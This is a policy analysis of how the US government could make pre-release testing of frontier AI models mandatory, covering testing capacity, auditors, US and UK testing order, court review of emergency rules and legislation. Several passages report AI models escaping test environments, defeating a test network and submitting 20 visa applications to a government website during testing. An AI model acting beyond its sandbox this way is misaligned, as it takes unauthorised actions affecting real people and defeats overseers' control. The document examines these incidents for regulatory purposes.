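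CAISI's written procedures are still some way from being a complete set of rules. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps people do harmful things they would otherwise find difficult. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate NIST service that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the platform. Such secret data would also suit a compulsory test.

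Testing has to protect the developer's model weights and methods from leaking through officials, and keep the officials' test questions hidden from the developer. US federal employees already commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but criminal law does not stop a foreign spy from stealing a file. According to *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026), CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on such methods in March 2026. Ideally, they would let each side run its part of a test without seeing what the other wants to hide. Until they are ready, officials could test a model on the developer's own computers, which keeps the weights in one place but lets the developer watch the test.

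### Who does what in Washington

CAISI's staff know how to test AI, but they cannot be expert in everything a model might help someone do. Checking whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work takes a chemist, possibly one with a security clearance. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that NIST announced a new multi-agency task force as part of the government's plan to evaluate models before release. CAISI's predecessor had already set up and chaired a similar group, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), in November 2024. Its members came from the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy, and Homeland Security (including CISA), and from the National Institutes of Health.

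CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations. The NSA and CISA help build the classified cyber benchmark, but much of CISA's work under Executive Order 14409 is defensive. The order directs CISA to speed up the protection of civilian federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

In August, two months after the order, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was still finalising the roles of NIST and CISA in evaluations. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. There is a reasonable case for two cyber tests, since the NSA can use knowledge of real attacks that CAISI could not put in an unclassified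 test. But if the two tests disagreed, a developer under a legal duty would need to know which result counted.

Administration officials outside both bodies have also made decisions about releases. The request to limit GPT-5.6 in June came from two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science and technology policy office, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Commerce Secretary issued the order against Anthropic that month. A mandate would have to assign these decisions to one named official.

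Outsiders would also need to see some results to judge whether the system worked. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (the text is in his office's *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Whether or not CAISI received that instruction, it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, and NIST has since listed one of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. All four model assessments that NIST lists from April 2026 onwards are of Chinese models, so the public learns more from CAISI about DeepSeek's models than about OpenAI's.

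### How many tests would run at once

A simple formula gives the average workload:

average tests under way = models submitted per year × days per test ÷ 365

Testing 40 models a year for 30 days each would mean running about 3.3 tests at once on average (40 × 30 ÷ 365). Forty is plausible because it would be fewer than three models from each of the roughly 15 companies that Commerce expected its 2024 reporting proposal to cover. The 30-day and 90-day columns below match the access periods in the June order and its earlier draft.

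| Models per year | 10 days per test | 30 days per test | 90 days per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 19.7 |

If each test occupied eight people full time, 3.3 tests would need about 26 people. CAISI could probably manage that on its current budget if it did little else. But it has also agreed to support AI evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys AI tools for federal agencies, and it continues to assess new Chinese models.

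The number of submissions also depends on what counts as a model. If developers had to resubmit each of the 40 models twice a year after significant changes, there would be 120 tests a year and almost ten under way at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked the White House to let them continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology, citing Politico. In A/B testing, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Requiring government tests of every version would overwhelm any testing body, but exempting them all would let a company give an untested version to many people.

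Another way to limit the workload is to leave out whole classes of models. The August framework covers only closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). This leaves out open models, for which a test before release is worth more. A developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad result, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

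Even with a fixed number of models, demand for testing would sometimes exceed the average. If 40 submissions a year arrived at random and independently, five or more tests would be due at the same time on about 24 per cent of days, so an agency that could run only four at once would often fall behind.

In practice, releases cluster because developers respond to each other's launches. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 all came out between 9 and 26 June 2026. If ten models arrived together at an agency with room for four, and each test took 30 days, the first four would finish after 30 days, the next four after 60 and the last two after 90. Developers would wait 54 days on average, even though four places would be enough for the yearly average of 3.3.

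Shorter tests would help more than the formula implies. If each test took ten days, testing of the same ten models would finish within 30 days. Otherwise, legislators have to decide what happens when testers miss the deadline. If the developer may release its model at that point, the most dangerous model of the year could go untested because it arrived in a busy month. Making the developer wait would prevent this, but a staff shortage would then temporarily ban the model's release.

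### Three ways to add capacity

Congress could pay for more government testers, who have no stake in a developer's sales but may have other interests. In March, NIST (2026) listed supporting the adoption of American AI among CAISI's aims, which could make CAISI's leaders reluctant to hold back an American product. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to use a model it is supposed to assess for danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the benchmark's standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

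Funding would not immediately produce testers. Skilled people can earn far more at the companies they would be examining, and those who handle classified tests need security clearances, which can take months. The June order did direct the federal personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, as Crowell noted. Fees could give testing bodies a steadier income. Congress dealt with slow drug reviews in 1992 by letting the FDA charge manufacturers and spend the money on reviewers.

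The Federation of American Scientists proposes a quicker source of staff, the federally funded research and development centres. These independent laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Under the proposal, they would check the evaluations and federal agencies would keep the final decision. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost. Its second proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new centre of this kind under the Commerce Department, on the grounds that no existing federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. Opening a new centre would presumably take longer than signing a contract with an existing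 one.

Accredited private auditors could expand faster than a government agency once the accreditation system was running, because they can pay market salaries. But the developer usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor that delays a profitable launch may not get the next contract. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and collecting their fees from developers.

Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake does not make the benchmark a bad one, and a benchmark is not an audit, but a rule on auditors would have to specify whether a company like Scale could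 examine Meta or its competitors.

Accreditation can also take years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2017 and required private testing bodies to requalify under stricter rules. The first qualified in January 2019. In 2023 the EU extended the transition for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, largely because too few bodies had qualified. If an AI law relied on private auditors, accreditation should start well before testing becomes mandatory.

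The fastest option is for developers to run the tests and government officials to check them, because developers already have the model, the computers and the experts. Developers also have the strongest conflict of interest. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 Max on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In 2020, a House committee investigation listed conflicts of interest in this arrangement among the failures that led to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

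Developers' tests have also been dangerous themselves. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames recent testing failures at AI companies on faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. A checker would therefore have to inspect the developer's containment as well as its results. Government testers make mistakes too, as AISI did with its router error, but AISI had no product to protect when it disclosed the mistake.

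Officials could combine the approaches by fully testing, say, ten of the 40 models for 30 days each and spending five days on each of the other 30, reading the developer's records and repeating some tests with secret tasks. The average number of jobs running at once would fall from 3.3 to about 1.2. The riskiest models should always get the full test, and developers would have to be unsure which others officials would choose.

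### Candour and early access

CAISI and AISI learn things from developers that would be difficult to demand by law. Developers supply models without safeguards, answer technical questions, and sometimes share versions still in development. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the statute described, wait until the deadline, and have lawyers review every answer first. It would also have a reason not to look for dangers it would have to report.

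But developers now cooperate partly out of self-interest. When the administration was preparing its testing plans in May, developers saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A mandate would remove that reason for cooperating, but a developer that expected to face the same testers several times a year would still want their trust.

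An episode in October shows how disclosure can go badly for a company. Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, incidents it had discovered in late September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by demanding remedies for anyone harmed and declaring that all AI companies must report incidents at once. Its leaders said the process was "not optional", but their statement cited no statute and set no penalty, so the demand created no enforceable duty.

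The officials had good reason to want the information sooner, but the company that came forward received a public warning that it would have avoided by hiding the incident. An enforceable duty could correct this by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Similarly, since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

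The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is one of its leaders, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Pentagon buys from AI developers and is in a legal fight with one of them, Anthropic. A company might speak more freely to CAISI, which has no power to punish it, than to the Pentagon. A legislature could protect that openness by keeping CAISI as the tester and giving enforcement to another agency, though developers would still assume that anything they told CAISI might reach the enforcer.

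### Whether American or British testers go first

AISI lost access to new models in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Politico report of 24 September, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The loss of access was unrelated to the models' safety or AISI's competence.

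Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

The security argument has some force. A model that can find flaws in American government computers is dangerous in anyone's hands until those flaws are fixed, and each extra copy or login could be stolen. But AISI is part of a close ally's government and had already handled unreleased models. If officials feared theft, they could have let AISI test on the developers' computers in the United States.

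The order of testing matters because time before release is short. If each government takes 30 days, testing one after the other takes 60 days instead of 30. A developer unwilling to wait that long would release after the American test, and AISI would examine a model that the public was already using. The United States would also have to do without AISI's results before release, including those from tests that CAISI may not have, such as the network that GPT-6.2 Astra defeated.

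The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and the Straits Times then carried a Reuters account, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI published its results for the two OpenAI models on 1 December. It had tested them without safeguards, which it could hardly have done unless OpenAI had helped.

A US testing law would secure CAISI's access to models but would not by itself prevent another interruption. AISI would still depend on the developers and on the American government's consent, unless the law let CAISI share models with it. Joint testing on the same computers would avoid a second 30-day period and a second copy of the model. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a precedent, although Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so there were no American secrets to protect.

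## How courts review emergency rules

A developer that receives an emergency testing order can sue the same day, and a judge can suspend the order long before a court decides whether it is lawful. In November 2021, a federal appeals court suspended OSHA's pandemic standard for large workplaces one day after the agency published it. Other emergency measures have stayed in force for months or years before a court found them unlawful.

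### What judges ask, and how a stay works

A US court reviewing a fast administrative measure usually asks four questions:

1. Does a statute give the agency this power?
2. If the agency skipped a step such as public comment, did the law allow that?
3. Did the agency have adequate reasons, based on evidence it had at the time?
4. Does the measure infringe constitutional rights, such as free speech or a fair hearing?

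The agency has to succeed on every question the challenger raises, while the challenger needs only one good answer.

Judges want evidence that waiting for public comment would have done harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation officials skipped public comment on rules for revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security threat. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted their reasons in 2004. In 2014 it rejected the Federal Communications Commission's claim that it had good cause to skip comment. The Commission had said that a fund for telephone captioning was about to run out of money but had not shown when.

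On the third question, judges set a measure aside if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. They do not ask whether they would have made the same choice.

Courts can take a year to answer all four questions, so challengers usually ask for a stay, which suspends the measure while the case continues. A preliminary injunction, which orders officials not to enforce the measure, has much the same effect. The law firm Jones Walker traces the modern test for a stay to *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. A court considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. An appeals court can also grant a very short stay to give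 itself time to read the papers, as one did in OSHA's case.

An AI developer would have a decent argument that it faces irreparable harm, because it normally cannot recover lost sales from the federal government and a rival may overtake its model during the case. But the government would warn of the harm the untested model could do in the meantime, and judges are reluctant to dismiss such a warning.

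### The drilling moratorium

On 28 May 2010, five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Companies that supplied boats and services to the rigs sued on 7 June. On 22 June, 25 days after the moratorium began, Judge Martin Feldman, of the federal district court in New Orleans, granted a preliminary injunction against it in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010).

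Salazar had a statute to rely on. *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster* (Schiff, 2010) explains that the department could impose a moratorium on an activity that would create an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm. But Feldman found no evidence that Salazar had balanced safety against the development of drilling leases or considered any alternative, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar*. Feldman also could not see why the failure of one rig, for reasons nobody yet fully understood, meant that all the others were dangerous. At least 19 companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs in the Gulf at the time, according to the opinion (vLex, 2010).

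The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* objected that Feldman never acknowledged the emergency in his decision. This is fair, since oil was still pouring into the Gulf when he ruled. But it does not explain why the department failed to consider a narrower measure, such as inspecting each rig before letting it continue.

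A government that halted every frontier release because one company's model had escaped would face the same objection. It would need some reason to think the other developers shared the fault. In the summer of 2026 it would have had one, because three developers reported similar incidents within weeks.

The Fifth Circuit appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium on 8 July, according to Environmental Law Reporter. Four days later Salazar issued a new one, which had a longer explanation and applied based on the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth. He lifted it on 12 October, before any court had stopped it. Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 for imposing the second moratorium, but the Fifth Circuit reversed his ruling in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

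An agency that loses in court because of poor reasoning can sometimes reissue the rule within weeks with better reasons, but not if it lacked the power to issue the rule.

### Drone registration

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required owners of small drones, both hobbyists and businesses, to register with the government. It published an interim final rule on 16 December and put it into effect five days later, claiming good cause because it expected people to receive huge numbers of drones for Christmas.

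In 2012, Congress barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" flown as a hobby. When the FAA issued a rule in 2015 requiring hobbyists to register, John Taylor, a model aircraft enthusiast, challenged it in court without a lawyer. The FAA argued that the law had always required owners to register aircraft and that it had merely decided to start enforcing this against hobbyists. On 19 May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument and annulled the rule as it applied to hobbyists. The judges did not need to decide whether the expected Christmas drone sales were good cause for skipping public comment. They accepted that registration might make flying safer, but said that only Congress could lift the ban.

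Congress restored the FAA's rule in a defence bill that President Trump signed on 12 December 2017, less than seven months after the ruling. Hundreds of thousands of people had registered under it in the 17 months before the court ruled. The rule was popular enough for Congress to restore it, but an AI agency could not count on that kind of support if the industry opposed its order.

### OSHA's vaccination-or-testing standard

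OSHA's emergency standard of 5 November 2021 required employers with at least 100 staff to ensure that each worker was vaccinated against Covid-19 or took a weekly test and wore a mask. It covered about 84 million people. After the Fifth Circuit suspended the standard, the lawsuits went to the Sixth Circuit, which reinstated it on 17 December. The Supreme Court suspended it again on 13 January 2022, by six votes to three, in *NFIB v. OSHA*.

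The majority held that Congress had let OSHA regulate workplace dangers, whereas people could catch Covid-19 at home, at school or at a football match. It noted that OSHA had never issued such a broad public health measure in its fifty years. But it said that OSHA could regulate jobs with a special risk, such as research on the virus or work in unusually crowded places. The three dissenters replied that the virus spreads easily in offices and factories, and that the statute covered it even if it also spread elsewhere.

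Formally, the Court had decided only that the challengers were likely to win. OSHA withdrew the emergency standard less than two weeks later.

On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court allowed the government to enforce a vaccination rule for workers at health facilities that received Medicare or Medicaid money. The government had also issued that rule without taking public comment first. Five justices accepted the approach of winter as good cause for doing so, and they found that the health secretary's power to set conditions for patients' safety covered the rule. Both rules responded to the same emergency, but the health rule fit the purpose of its statute much more closely.

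The government would have to show a similar connection for an AI order based on a law about exports or military supply. The Commerce Department could more easily defend tests of whether foreign users can get hacking tools from a model than tests of whether the model gives American teenagers bad advice.

### Tariffs and the major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, a court expects clear permission from Congress before it accepts that an agency has a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power stations. Justices are more suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old law, or when Congress has considered granting the power but has not done so.

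The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has not settled what counts as vast significance under the doctrine. It also has not settled whether the doctrine is a separate requirement that Congress speak clearly or just one tool for finding a statute's best meaning.

The U.S. Supreme Court's biggest recent case on emergency powers, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), left that second question open. The president had argued that IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, allowed him to impose tariffs because it lets him "regulate" importation. On 20 February, six justices rejected that argument and three dissented, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

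Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026). He also rejected an exception for foreign affairs. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on this point, so it is not a binding majority ruling. The other three justices in the majority thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* quotes Roberts as observing that IEEPA does not mention tariffs and that no earlier president had read it to allow them.

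The ruling does limited damage to the case for AI testing under IEEPA. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* identifies the core of the opinion as the difference between regulating and taxing, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Testing a product before its sale is an ordinary kind of regulation. A testing order under IEEPA would still have to concern foreign transactions, and it would fare badly in court if it had no limits. The appeals court in the tariff case had described the tariffs as "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA*. A court could say the same of an order that covered every advanced model until further notice.

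The tariffs also show how long an unlawful emergency measure can last. The president announced the broadest ones in April 2025, and two lower courts ruled against him that May. But lower courts put both rulings on hold during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, more than ten months after the announcement.

### An imagined testing order after *Loper Bright*

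For forty years under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it has held that view for a long time, and they still give agencies some latitude on questions of fact.

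Suppose an AI model shuts down a hospital network and the Commerce Department responds within a week. Assuming Congress has kept the Defense Production Act in force, Commerce invokes section 705, which lets the government obtain information. Its order requires every frontier developer to send in its existing test results, give CAISI a working copy of each new model, and wait for CAISI's approval before releasing it.

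The first duty would probably survive a court challenge. Section 705 covers information that the president considers "appropriate", and the Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes uses words like that to give officials discretion. Judges would still decide how far that discretion extends.

The second duty is more doubtful. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that running a model through a hacking test is an "inspection" of property. Before 2024 it might have won by showing that this reading was reasonable, but now it must show that its reading is the best one. A reading it adopted the week after an incident would carry little weight of its own.

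The third duty would probably fail even without the major questions doctrine, because section 705 does not give anyone the power to stop a sale. The doctrine would weaken Commerce's position further because nobody has used the section to hold back a product, a release ban would affect one of the country's most valuable industries, and several bills in Congress would create some of the same powers. A judge could infer from those bills that the power does not exist yet.

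Commerce should therefore write the three duties as separate provisions, because a court might strike down a single combined duty entirely. It should also state that it wants the other duties to remain in force if a court strikes one down. The drone rule still applied to businesses after the court annulled it for hobbyists.

### National security and the two Anthropic rulings

Courts are more cautious when officials say that a delay would endanger the country. Two courts considered that argument in 2026 and reached opposite results, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a dispute with the company over military uses of Claude.

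Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The company sued in both on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that took effect on 2 April. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April, four weeks after Anthropic asked for one, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges did not consider who was likely to win. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an armed conflict.

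Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had gone beyond the statute. Their only justification was a four-page memorandum they wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. She also thought Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

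The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas held that motive was irrelevant, and that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

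Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deception by "nefarious actors". CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, agreed with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that suppliers could no longer safely negotiate limits on how the government uses their products. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* sided with the government, arguing that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

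The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutory questions than on free speech. The Pentagon argued in September that the two designations were separate actions under separate laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The law in Lin's case covers risks from an "adversary", a term that is harder to apply to an American company than the other law's "any person". But this difference in wording cannot explain why the two courts also disagreed about the government's reasons for acting.

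On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November.

Even if the September ruling survives, it would only partly support a compulsory testing order. Katsas said that assessments of national security call for "more deference", and a court could defer in the same way to an agency's prediction about what a model might do. But he interpreted the statute himself, and it clearly let the Pentagon exclude suppliers. He was also reviewing choices the government made as a customer. Lin thought that the broader measures in her case, including a ban on defence contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, were an exercise of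 sovereign power and deserved less leeway. An order to every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government, would also be an exercise of sovereign power.

Congress can also limit court review, as it did for export controls. But the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which Lawfare cites, that courts can still hear constitutional claims unless Congress clearly meant to exclude them.

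| Measure | Issued | When a court order stopped it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling moratorium | 28 May 2010 | After 25 days | Inadequate reasons |
| Drone registration for hobbyists | 16 December 2015 | After 17 months | A statute forbade it |
| OSHA standard | 5 November 2021 | After one day, and again after 69 days | Likely beyond the statute |
| Broadest IEEPA tariffs | April 2025 | After more than ten months | Beyond the statute |
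| Anthropic designation, California case | 3 March 2026 | After 30 days | Retaliation, no prior hearing and other faults |
| Anthropic designation, D.C. case | 3 March 2026 | Still in force in mid-November | Court upheld it |

### Whether a release control restricts speech

Developers could also argue that publishing a model is speech and that requiring permission first is censorship. They would start with the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that this was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to get a court's decision. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also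 held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

It is less clear that model weights qualify as speech, since people cannot read them as they read source code. A model's answers are in ordinary language, but no person wrote them. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

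The government's best reply is that officials can regulate what code does even when code is speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function, not any message in it. Such a rule must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used a similar test in January 2025 to uphold the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The Court gave weight to the government's national security judgement, though in that case Congress had made the decision.

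This reply works well for a test of whether a model can break into a network, because a break-in is dangerous whatever the model writes along the way. It is weaker for a test of whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, because there the information itself is the concern. It would hardly work for a test of political bias.

The length of the wait also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to approve a film or go to court within a brief, fixed period. If a judge applied that rule to AI, a developer could release its model after, say, 30 days unless officials had gone to court to stop it. An understaffed testing body would then have to choose between going to court before it had finished testing and allowing the release.

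Courts are less likely to block reporting duties, but they sometimes do. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. An AI model's score on a hacking test is more clearly factual than an opinion about hate speech, so a court would probably be more willing to let the government require companies to report it.

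### Drafting an emergency measure that lasts

Clear statutory text protects an emergency rule better than anything else. The OSHA standard had a six-month limit and served as a proposal for public comment, but neither feature saved it once the justices decided that Congress had probably not given OSHA the power to issue it. An agency without clear power should require less of companies, because an order to report incidents might survive under a statute too weak to support a ban on releases.

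The agency also needs to complete a factual record before it signs the order. For AI, this would include logs of the incident, test results, and evidence that models from the other covered developers could do the same thing. The agency should explain why milder measures, such as asking for a fix within a week, would not be enough. Judges can read classified parts of the record in private. Officials should also avoid posting angrily about the developer on social media, since Lin used such posts as evidence of retaliation.

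A narrow scope makes the record easier to build. The agency could limit the order to models above a stated level of hacking ability and to the kind of danger the incident revealed. It should name every developer whose models meet that description, because an order that singled out a critic of the administration would invite another retaliation claim.

An expiry date helps to show that a measure is proportionate, but Salazar's moratorium had one and a court still blocked it. Short time limits also leave courts little time to rule. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to decide Anthropic's request for a stay, so a developer challenging a 30-day test might not get a decision until the test was nearly over. If the whole order expired after a few months, a court might never rule on it, as may happen with the June export controls.

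The agency should invite comments as soon as it issues the measure, and answer them in a permanent rule that replaces it. By then it would have the first test results, which could justify the permanent rule much better than the incident alone.

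## The legislative route and how long it takes

Congress can give an agency a clear power to test products, so that officials do not have to rely on a broad reading of an old law in an emergency. It did this for medicines within nine months of a mass poisoning in 1937, and for the electricity grid within two years of the 2003 blackout. Much of the text of both laws already existed. Congress also already had AI bills before it when developers began disclosing escapes from test environments in mid-2026, but it had not passed any of them by 5 December.

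### What a statute can add

Congress can change an agency's powers, staff and penalties in one law, while an agency acting alone has to work with those it already has. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). CAISI would receive the authorised money only if Congress also provided it in annual spending laws.

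GAAIA would also move CAISI out of NIST and let it make binding rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers this rulemaking power perhaps the most important advantage over state laws. Illinois, for example, has a law requiring AI developers to undergo audits, but no agency has explicit power to write rules for the auditors, whom the developers pay. Under GAAIA, CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke an auditor's licence.

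Bullock also noted that the draft would let CAISI penalise a developer that failed to hire an auditor, but perhaps not one that hired an auditor and ignored the findings. He wanted Congress to add an explicit penalty for ignoring them, because courts have grown sceptical of agencies that read such powers into general language.

Congress can change who is liable for harm, which a testing agency usually cannot do. One bill from December 2026 would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless they committed wilful misconduct.

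Congress can also override, or pre-empt, state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that GAAIA would block, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock doubted that courts would confine this to state laws on catastrophic risk. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court found that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock considered GAAIA the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption would make it harmful overall.

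A clear statute would settle whether an agency has the power to act, the issue on which OSHA's pandemic standard failed in court. Developers could still raise constitutional objections, such as a free-speech claim against a ban on publishing a model.

### The sulfanilamide deaths and the 1938 drug law

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no federal law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

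The American Medical Association received the first reports of deaths from the drug Elixir Sulfanilamide on 11 October 1937, from doctors in Tulsa. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days later. Under section 505, a company had to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress gave companies a year to comply with most of the Act, but section 505 applied from the day of signing.

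The nine months understate how long the law took, because supporters had introduced the first version of the bill in June 1933. They spent more than four years arguing with manufacturers and with each other, partly about who should police advertising. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, and by the time of the deaths, Congress had debated the definitions, inspections and penalties at length.

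Even so, the pending bill did not require safety tests before sale. Senator Royal Copeland introduced that requirement separately on 1 December 1937, and Congress later merged it into the larger bill. The testing clause became law less than seven months after he introduced it, and because the larger bill already existed, Congress did not have to build a whole regulatory system in a hurry.

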